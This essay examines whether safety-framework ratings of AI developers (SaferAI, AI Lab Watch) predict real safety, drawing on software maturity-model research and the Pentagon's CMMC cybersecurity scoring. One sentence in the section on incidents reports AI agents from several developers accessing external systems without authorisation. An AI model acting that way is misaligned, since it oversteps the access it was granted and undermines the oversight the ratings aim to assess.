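El Emam and Birk (1999), in *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability*, studied how well organisations work out what their software has to do. Assessors rated this process in 56 projects around the world, and questionnaires recorded how well the projects went. In organisations with more than 50 IT staff, projects with higher ratings were more productive, probably because teams had less work to redo. The ratings were unrelated to the other results, such as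 keeping to the budget. In smaller organisations, they were unrelated to every result.

In large organisations, a higher rating for software design went with better results on five of the six measures El Emam and Goldenson list, all except productivity. For small organisations, they report only one link between any process and any result. El Emam and Birk suggest that the scale may not suit small organisations, or that the process they studied may matter less there. A criterion about risk committees could likewise mean less for a small AI developer than for a large one.

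### Why a total can predict more than its parts

El Emam and Birk show mathematically why a total such as SaferAI's can predict results better than the individual ratings do. They use the correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two things rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such relationship. If *k* ratings use the same scale and count equally, the correlation between their total and a result is:

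r = k × v / √(k + k(k − 1) × c)

Here *v* is the average correlation between one rating and the result, and *c* is the average correlation between two ratings. Suppose each of 65 criteria has a correlation of 0.1 with safety, and the correlation between any two criteria is 0.2. The total then has a correlation of 0.22 with safety, more than twice that of any single criterion.

The total could therefore help a customer choose between developers even if each criterion alone is not very informative. But a developer couldn't tell from it which of the 65 practices to improve. For that reason, El Emam and Birk think studies of totals are most useful for choosing a supplier and much less useful for improving a process.

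### Do higher levels prevent the worst failures?

A company can halve its defects by removing harmless ones. Hewlett-Packard set out to reduce both the density of defects in its released software and the number of serious defects tenfold within five years. After nine years, the density had fallen sixfold, but the number of serious defects, which would matter more for AI safety, had fallen only by a factor of 2.5.

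*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) uses unusually good data on this question. Over twenty years, one firm developed an inventory system with 7.7 million lines of code and rose from level 1 to level 5. The records covered 6,190 defects that the firm or its customer found before accepting the software, and 1,355 that users found afterwards. Both the firm and the customer checked how severe each defect was. About 60% were severe, meaning the software crashed or an important function failed.

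For defects found before acceptance, each additional level lowered the chance that a defect was severe by about 2.7 percentage points. For defects found by users, the reduction was larger, at roughly 14 percentage points for an average defect. The coefficients in the statistical model were −0.069 before acceptance and −0.370 for defects found by users. These figures allow for the size and complexity of the software and for how clearly the customer had specified it.

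Higher levels helped more when the software was large or complex, and less when the requirements were ambiguous. The second finding is worrying for frontier AI, because nobody can yet specify exactly what a safe AI model must do in every situation.

Following one firm and one system removes many differences between companies that could distort the results. But the firm's level mostly rose over time, and its staff may have gained experience and better tools over the same years. The level fell from 3 to 2 in the thirteenth year and then recovered, but one short reversal isn't enough to separate the levels' contribution to the improvement from that of everything else that changed.

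### The companies that nobody studies

Companies choose whether to be assessed, and those whose programmes fail are unlikely to publicise it. El Emam and Goldenson note that all the case studies they cite are success stories. Companies at low levels also tend to keep poor records. In one survey of 300 programmes for measuring software development, fewer than 75 counted as successful by 1990. A researcher who needs reliable defect figures will therefore study mostly well-run companies.

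Published success stories can make higher levels look more beneficial than they are. But if a statistical study leaves out the weakest companies, the remaining ones differ less from each other, which can hide a real benefit.

Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects from four organisations, all at level 5. Most of the factors that earlier research had linked to effort, quality and development time mattered less in these projects. This fits the prediction that results vary less in mature organisations, but the sample contained no projects at lower levels to compare them with.

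Even a study that includes weak companies can't easily show that higher levels cause better results, because a company that can afford an assessment may also be able to hire better engineers. El Emam and Goldenson found that higher levels generally went with better performance, with some signs that the benefit shrinks towards the top. But none of the studies they reviewed proved that the levels were the cause. Their judgment also deserves some caution, because Goldenson worked at the institute that developed the CMM.

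Ratings of safety frameworks have a similar problem. SaferAI scores the twelve developers that signed the 2024 Seoul pledge and published a framework. Another six companies signed the pledge but had not published one. If publishing a framework affects risk, comparing only the twelve would not show it.

### Bach's criticism: process instead of competence

James Bach, who was then working on development processes at the software company Borland, argued in *The Immaturity of CMM* (Bach, 1994) that the model revered process and ignored people. He thought it assumed that a good process could make up for mediocre staff. But nobody has written down steps that let a mediocre person play good chess, and he thought software problems were at least as complex.

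His best evidence was companies whose levels didn't match their results. Microsoft and Borland were successful and innovative, but he placed them at level 1, the same level as any failed startup. A government auditor had told him that IBM scored high, although it had mishandled a large project for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

Bach also described two ways levels could do damage. Companies could develop "level envy" and pursue the next level instead of better software. The pressure to move up is greater when a contract depends on the level. Companies could also end up with two processes, a simple official one and a richer one that staff used in secret. An assessor who read only the official documents would learn little about how the company worked.

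Bill Curtis, who had helped write the CMM, replied in *A Mature View of the CMM* that the model was meant to support talented people by helping them coordinate their work. He said that projects full of talented people often failed because coordination broke down, and that there were never enough brilliant individuals to rescue every project. The Software Engineering Institute was also developing a separate model for recruiting, training and keeping good staff.

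Curtis was less impressed by the makers of personal computer software than Bach was. He wrote that most of the companies that had advertised in 1983 and 1984 no longer existed, and that the survivors were notorious for late and faulty products. One large company told customers that they used its software at their "sole risk".

IBM officials had admitted that the aviation project went wrong because they bypassed many of their standard processes to meet an unrealistic schedule. This is a good defence of the processes, which can't help a project that doesn't use them, but a poor defence of the level, because a customer who had chosen IBM for its high level would still have got the failed project. An AI developer racing a competitor could bypass its safety framework in the same way, and its score would stay the same until someone found out.

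Curtis largely agreed with Bach about level envy. In the early 1990s, he had heard executives repeat the slogan "Level 5 by 1995!", and by 1994 they had lowered their goal to level 2 or 3. His institute trained evaluators to compare contractors' strengths and weaknesses instead of their levels. Bach (1997) wrote about Judy Bamberger, who applied the CMM but ignored its levels and ratings. By 1999, Bach himself considered the model useful as a list of issues, though not as a philosophy.

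They also disagreed about the evidence. Bach thought the success stories could equally show the benefits of people working together to achieve anything, and he wanted controlled comparisons with other methods. Curtis would have welcomed an experiment, but had found few companies willing to be in the control group. He blamed failed improvement programmes mostly on poor execution. That may often be right, but attributing every failure to poor execution would mean that none could be evidence against the model.

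Later research partly supports both of them. Some studies found that the ability of individuals, such as the lead architect, affected the quality of the work. Another study controlled for staff ability and still found fewer defects at higher levels. Process therefore seems to help, but a level leaves out staff ability, which also matters. SaferAI's percentages leave it out too, because a reader of the framework can't tell whether the people who test for dangerous capabilities are good at it.

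### Do ratings of AI developers agree?

Without outcome studies for AI, we can at least check whether different ratings put the same developers on top. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scorecard gives Google DeepMind 21%.

The AI Lab Watch and SaferAI ratings agree quite well on the order of the companies. They have six developers in common, which makes 15 pairs, and both ratings put the same developer ahead in 12 of them. In one pair, AI Lab Watch has xAI and Microsoft tied. The ratings disagree on the other two pairs because AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind above OpenAI and Meta, while SaferAI puts it below them. Two random orderings of six companies would match this well less than one time in ten.

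Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference over Meta to the evidence. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and more detail on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on words such as "may". AI Lab Watch also considers what the companies do. One can check this explanation by multiplying the gap in each AI Lab Watch category by the category's weight:

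| Category | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points added to Google DeepMind's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 29% | 1% | 7.56 |
| Safety research | 56% | 28% | 3.92 |
| Planning | 26% | 0% | 1.56 |
| Scheming | 8% | 2% | 1.26 |
| Information sharing | 13% | 0% | 1.04 |
| Security | 5% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Misuse | 4% | 0% | 0.48 |
| Total | | | 16.42 |

Google DeepMind gets 70% of its lead from risk assessment and safety research, where developers earn credit for running tests and publishing results. Most of the disagreement therefore probably comes from different evidence.

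The Future of Life Institute's letter grades point the same way. In 2026, its reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C− for their safety frameworks alone, the smallest possible difference. However, the reviewers may have read newer versions of the frameworks than SaferAI did.

Some of the difference may still be error, since changing a few judgments could reverse SaferAI's one-point gap. AI Lab Watch's assessor could have scored only the frameworks, using SaferAI's criteria, to show how much the scores depend on the assessor.

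Agreement between ratings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the rating organisations learn from each other and may share the same mistakes. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for information about xAI, and the Future of Life Institute has hosted scores that were very probably SaferAI's earlier ones.

### How a score goes out of date

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at 34%. Anthropic has since replaced that version with version 3, which no longer includes the unilateral commitment to pause.

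The change would hardly show in the total. SaferAI's criterion on pausing makes up 3.25% of the overall score:

25% × 65% × 20% = 3.25%

Anthropic scored 50% on it. If that fell to 0% and nothing else changed, its total would fall by only 1.6 points, from 34.25% to about 32.6%. That would put Anthropic just behind OpenAI's 33.25%, but few readers would guess from such a small drop that the company had abandoned one of its best-known promises. Its actual new score could be higher or lower, because Anthropic may have changed other parts of the policy too.

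A developer can also have more than one relevant document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI kept scoring the policy because it was more comprehensive. Someone who scored the framework instead could get a different result for the same company in the same month.

A rating organisation could reduce the confusion by printing the document's version and date next to each score, and marking the score as expired when the developer replaces the document. It could also report changes to a few important commitments separately, so that the total doesn't hide them.

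### Can incidents test the ratings?

One test of a rating is whether developers with low scores break more promises or have more accidents. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card fits its low overall score of 16% from SaferAI. It fits less well with the scores from AI Lab Watch, which that month gave xAI 28% for information sharing, more than twice Google DeepMind's 13%. One incident can support almost any rating if people choose which score to cite after they know what happened.

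In 2026, AI agents from several developers accessed external computer systems without authorisation. Such an incident shows that the developer's controls failed that time, whatever score the developer had. But counting incidents wouldn't show which developer has the worst controls, because outsiders learn only about the incidents that a company notices and discloses.

Suppose developer A has ten such incidents in a year, notices eight and publishes all eight. Developer B has twenty, notices four and publishes one. Developer A then appears to have eight times as many incidents as B, although it has half as many. Good monitoring and openness earn a higher score in most ratings, so the higher-rated developer could easily have the worse public record.

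The developers also face different risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest SaferAI scores and some of the most capable models. Cohere scores 8%, but if its models can do less damage, it could still pose less risk than either. A study that didn't account for this might find that developers with higher scores have more incidents, even if every practice SaferAI rewards makes a developer safer.

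There are also too few developers to test reliably whether higher scores go with fewer incidents. If the true correlation were −0.3, a study of twelve developers would have only about a 15% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. An 80% chance would require about 85 developers, far more than have published frameworks. As long as no developer has caused a catastrophe of the kind frameworks are meant to prevent, scores can't be correlated with such catastrophes at all.

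### What better data would look like

Researchers could test whether documents reflect practice before an accident happens. Auditors with access to a developer's records could list the promises in its framework and check how many the developer kept for each new model. If a developer that scored 34% kept nine out of ten promises and one that scored 20% kept half, the higher score would reflect better practice as well as better writing.

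To test whether the practices work, outside experts could spend the same number of hours trying to get dangerous help from each developer's models. They could then compare their success rates with SaferAI's scores for safeguards against misuse. This would be fairer than counting published incidents because every developer would face the same test.

Developers could also report incidents and near misses using a shared definition, along with how much work their agents had done, since ten incidents in a million tasks is a much lower rate than ten in a thousand. The inventory system study is a useful precedent because the customer checked the severity of each defect, so the developer didn't decide it alone. Hewlett-Packard's experience suggests recording severity for AI incidents too, since the total could fall while the number of serious incidents barely changes.

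With such data, researchers could follow each developer over time instead of comparing companies with very different models. Twelve developers with five releases each would provide 60 observations, although these would be less informative than 60 independent cases because releases from the same company would resemble each other. Cases in which a developer changed one practice and little else would be the most informative. For example, if a developer's models became harder to misuse soon after it introduced outside testing, that would be some evidence that the testing helped, especially if models from developers that hadn't made the change showed no similar improvement.

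## What happens when contracts or laws depend on the score?

A low score from SaferAI can embarrass an AI developer, but it has no automatic consequences. US defence contractors, by contrast, can lose a contract if their cybersecurity falls short, and they may have to pay the government millions of dollars if they knowingly overstate it. Their experience gives some idea of what could happen to ratings of AI developers once money depends on the scores.

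### How the Pentagon scores its suppliers

Since 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information have had to follow a NIST standard called SP 800-171, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. The standard has 110 security requirements. NIST doesn't say which of them matter most, so the Department of Defense added its own weights. In the method that the Department of Defense's *NIST Requirement Notice* describes, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it doesn't meet:

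| Points lost | Number of requirements | What could happen if the contractor doesn't meet one | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Attackers could do serious damage or steal protected information. | Letting only authorised users into the system |
| 3 | 14 | The harm would be specific and confined. | Encrypting protected information on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | The effect would be limited or indirect. | Not reusing a user's identifier for a set period |
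| 3 or 5 | 2 | The harm depends on how much the contractor has done. | Multi-factor authentication |

The remaining requirement is a written security plan. It has no point value because an assessor can't carry out the assessment without one.

A contractor that met none of the other 109 requirements would lose 313 points:

42 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 313

A contractor's lowest possible score is −203, according to *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a set of slides from the DoD's chief information officer. Because requirements carry different weights, a contractor that misses 30 of them gets 80 if each is worth one point and −40 if each is worth five.

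Contractors need a score of at least 88 to pass, and they must also fully meet the critical requirements. The department therefore combines a weighted sum with a gate rule.

### Why only two requirements earn partial credit

The current federal regulation, the eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, keeps these point values. Each requirement has one or more objectives, and a contractor that misses any of them fails the whole requirement. Drafts and unapproved policies don't count as evidence.

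The two exceptions are multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way, and validated encryption, which has passed federal testing. A contractor loses three points instead of five if it uses multi-factor authentication only for remote users and those with special privileges. It loses five points if it doesn't encrypt protected information at all, and three if its encryption works but hasn't passed the tests.

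The department's reason is that these two measures can be partially effective. Companies usually introduce multi-factor authentication for remote and privileged users first, because there are fewer of them and an attacker could do more damage with their accounts. Partial work on other requirements may protect very little. For instance, if a contractor doesn't restrict access to authorised users, its other access controls are ineffective.

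Partial credit would also make the scores harder to check. The Department of Defense wants an objective assessment, and both exceptions have a middle level that an assessor can confirm without estimating a percentage. For example, a company with 200 staff might have ten remote or privileged users. It loses three points if only those ten use multi-factor authentication and five if only the other 190 do, because the deduction depends on which users are covered rather than how many.

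The rule also gives contractors no points for planning to fix a gap, though they need a plan for each one. In the department's example, multi-factor authentication that is 75% complete still counts as "not implemented".

Assessors still have to use judgment, because a requirement can count as fully met despite a temporary problem. If a software update invalidates the approval of a contractor's encryption, the contractor keeps its points as long as it has a suitable plan and is making progress. The department sets no time limit and requires only what is reasonable. Two assessors could disagree about when a temporary problem has become permanent, and the contractor would either keep all the points or lose them.

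### What self-scoring produced

For eight years, the government relied largely on contractors to report their own compliance. According to CSIS, the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found that all of them violated the NIST standard. Ten is a small sample, and nobody seems to have published an official comparison of self-reported and independently assessed scores across the industry.

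Contractors don't all claim perfect scores. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) reports a survey in which the average self-reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026. Before 2025, the average had never been positive. But contractors' confidence in the accuracy of their scores fell significantly over the same year. They may have exaggerated more as the deadline for outside checks approached, or preparing for those checks may have shown them how easy it is to make mistakes. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services to contractors and benefits if they doubt their own scores.

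Contractors that overstate their security risk a case under the False Claims Act, which makes companies liable for knowingly submitting false claims for payment to the government. Whistleblowers can bring a case themselves and keep part of the money. Recent settlements include:

- **ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace: $13 million.** The government alleged that the companies submitted inaccurate assessments and lacked the required security plans for much of the period from 2018 to 2024. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that a company can be liable even if the government doesn't identify a cyberattack or data breach.
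- **Raytheon, RTX and Nightwing: $8.4 million.** The case covered 29 contracts and subcontracts. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the whistleblower, a former director of engineering at Raytheon, was due to receive about $1.5 million of the settlement.
- **MORSE: $4.6 million.** SecurityWeek reports that a whistleblower accused the company of inflating its score and using email services that didn't meet the government's requirements.
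- **Honeywell Aerospace: $2.04 million.** The allegations concerned one business unit and one defence contract, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*.
- **Aero Turbine and Gallant Capital Partners: $1.75 million.** The Justice Department gave the contractor and the private equity company credit for cooperating in a case about an Air Force contract.
- **LOGZONE: $507,144.** The case concerned two Navy contracts. The law firm Sidley took it as a sign that the government was looking more closely at self-assessments, in *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026).

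A settlement doesn't prove every allegation, but these cases show why definite requirements are useful. A court can establish whether a company had a security plan or used an approved email service. It would be much harder to prove that a company knowingly lied when it called its security "largely adequate".

Still, the law is enforced against few contractors. An overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Recent developments in FCA cybersecurity enforcement for government contractors*, covers seven settlements, including one over software in gene-sequencing machines. About 80,000 defence contractors handle information sensitive enough to require all 110 security measures. Most of those that inflate their scores will probably not be penalised.

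### The move to outside checks, and the pause

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to replace some of this trust with verification. Under the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), certain contractors must reach a particular level before they can win a contract:

| Level | Who needs it | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|---|
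| 1 | Contractors with basic, non-public contract information | Meet every basic requirement. There is no partial pass. |
| 2 | Contractors with sensitive unclassified information | Follow the NIST standard with 110 requirements. |
| 3 | Contractors on high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers | Get a perfect score at level 2, then meet additional requirements worth one point each. |

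CMMC levels describe how much protection the information needs, much like the table of required levels for more capable AI models. Despite the word "maturity" in its name, CMMC doesn't mainly measure how maturely a company manages its security.

The department began phasing in the requirements in November 2025, with self-assessments at first. From November 2026, many level 2 contractors would have needed an assessment by an accredited outside organisation, generally every three years. The assessors would read policies and technical records, interview staff and test some of the security measures.

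There may not have been enough assessors. CSIS counted 92 approved organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025, while ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* puts the number of contractors at level 2 at about 80,000. If all of them needed an outside assessment every three years, each organisation would have to complete about 290 a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that the department had not planned for all the outside factors that could hinder the programme.

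The department said it changed course mainly because of cost. It estimated that a small company's first outside assessment at level 2 would cost about $102,000, of which only $31,000 would go to the assessors. The US Small Business Administration estimated that certification would cost a small business about $594,000 in total.

But many of these costs don't come from the outside check. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the Small Business Administration estimated a cost of about $389,000 for companies that could assess themselves, roughly two-thirds of the figure for those that need an outside assessment. CSIS points out that critics sometimes confuse the cost of an assessment with the cost of meeting the standard, which contractors should have been meeting since 2017.

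On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the outside assessments before they became a general requirement. On 3 September, it told contracting officers to remove them from contracts and calls for bids. Self-assessments and the underlying security rules stayed in force. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force proposed short- and medium-term changes in October. The outside assessments were still suspended when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

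One of those contractors, Lyndon Lattie, said his five-person company had received a quote of almost $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, he wanted the government to mark more clearly which information needs protection, so that fewer companies would need to reach level 2. He didn't want the requirements themselves to be easier.

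The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, argues that nothing can replace a third-party check. It has an interest in this view, but the inspector general's findings support it. Outside assessors also need supervision. A government audit found weaknesses in how the programme vets assessors, as the law firm Wiley reports in *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*.

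### Seeking a certificate for its own sake

Suppliers now pursue CMMC levels much as software companies once pursued maturity levels. Large contractors increasingly require level 2 from small suppliers, even when the suppliers' current work involves no sensitive information. CSIS explains this as a kind of insurance, because the large contractor may need to share such information later. Suppliers therefore need the certificate to do business with these contractors, whether or not the extra security protects anything.

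An industry of advisers has also grown up around the assessments. In a survey reported by MeriTalk, 97% of contractors that had been through an outside assessment used a consultant or managed service provider to prepare. Advisers can help a company become more secure as well as pass, and in 74% of cases the outside help supplemented the company's own work instead of replacing it. Even so, only 63% said they had passed on their first attempt, so the assessments were evidently not a formality.

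A factory could score 110 and still have a serious weakness that the requirements didn't cover. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that compliance only shows where a company stands at one point in time, and that CMMC didn't address how to make a manufacturing line resilient to cyberattacks.

### What frontier AI laws ask for

Frontier AI laws have begun to refer to safety frameworks, but they ask for different things.

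The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain risk management criteria. The Code therefore requires more than having a framework, but it doesn't grade developers on a scale. How much the AI Office has to judge adequacy depends on the wording of each criterion. For example, it could answer yes or no to whether a developer has stated a risk tolerance, but it would have to judge whether the developer's safeguards are sufficient.

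California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they manage the risks of models they use internally. California's Attorney General can take a developer to court for not publishing a framework or not following it, and the developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Enforcement doesn't depend on whether the framework sets a high enough standard. Stelling and colleagues note that it is also legally unclear what counts as a violation.

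Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer has kept its promises, which mostly means reviewing records, or whether those promises are good enough, which takes expert judgment. Passing the first check would be weak evidence that the promises are good enough.

SB 53 could give developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer writes that it "will" halt training if a required safeguard fails, and another writes that it "may consider" halting. If both continue training after a failure, the first has broken its framework and risks a fine, while the second probably has not broken its own. SaferAI would give the first developer a higher score for its firmer promise.

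Defence contractors can't protect themselves in this way, because NIST writes the requirements. A frontier AI law could similarly specify a minimum that every framework must contain. Ziosi and colleagues recommend, for example, that developers state in advance what a risk evaluation can lead to, such as strengthening safeguards, halting development or not releasing the model, and that they record how they reached each decision. An auditor could fairly easily check that a developer had done both.

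Other recommendations would be harder to enforce. Ziosi and colleagues also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient and to explain how they weigh any remaining risk against the expected benefits. International risk management standards cover these questions, but often abstractly, and the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards only every five years. A law that relied on them could be out of date for much of that time.

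### Grading the evidence as well as the developer

The Department of Defense also grades how much confidence a score deserves. AI regulators could adapt this idea, as in the last column of this table:

| Confidence | Who assesses a defence contractor | A possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The contractor scores itself. | The developer scores its own practices. |
| Medium | Trained government staff review the contractor's security plan. | Outsiders read the safety framework, as SaferAI does. |
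| High | Trained government staff also examine evidence that the measures are in place. | Auditors inspect records, interview staff and see the safeguards in operation. |

Even a high-confidence assessment can leave gaps. The department introduced remote assessments during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it acknowledges that they don't fully cover the requirements.

These labels would help readers compare scores from different sources. A developer that gives itself 80% may be doing worse than one that gets 60% from auditors with full access. A regulator could also require higher confidence as models become more dangerous. For example, a developer might assess itself while its models are harmless but need an outside audit later.

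Readers could mistake the label "high confidence" for "low risk", but an auditor can be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Each label should therefore always appear next to the score it describes.

### Rewarding progress or proving a breach

The case for graded scores is that they reward improvement short of full compliance. A contractor whose score rises from −50 to 60 has probably closed some dangerous gaps, but a pass-or-fail rating would not show this progress because both scores are below the pass mark of 88. Universities, which also do defence research, have asked for more flexibility in the requirements themselves (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

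Yes/no requirements are easier to enforce because they leave less to argue about. If a law required AI developers to reach 50% on SaferAI's criterion for pausing, a developer with 25% could hire an expert to argue that its policy deserved 50%. If the law instead required each developer's framework to name who can order a halt, the developer would have to show where its framework does so.

The Pentagon's method has some of both advantages. Nearly all of its items are yes/no, so an assessor or a court can check them one by one, and the total still records progress. But the total doesn't reflect progress within an item. A company that extends multi-factor authentication from 40% to 75% of its ordinary staff has become safer but gains no points.

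A pass mark also makes a single point matter more to companies just below it. One more point makes little difference to a contractor at 60, but it could decide whether a contractor at 87 can bid for a contract, which gives that company a strong reason to call a doubtful requirement met. A legal pass mark for AI developers would create the same temptation, and graded items would make it easier to give in to, because a developer could claim that it had honestly read "partially addressed" as "largely addressed".
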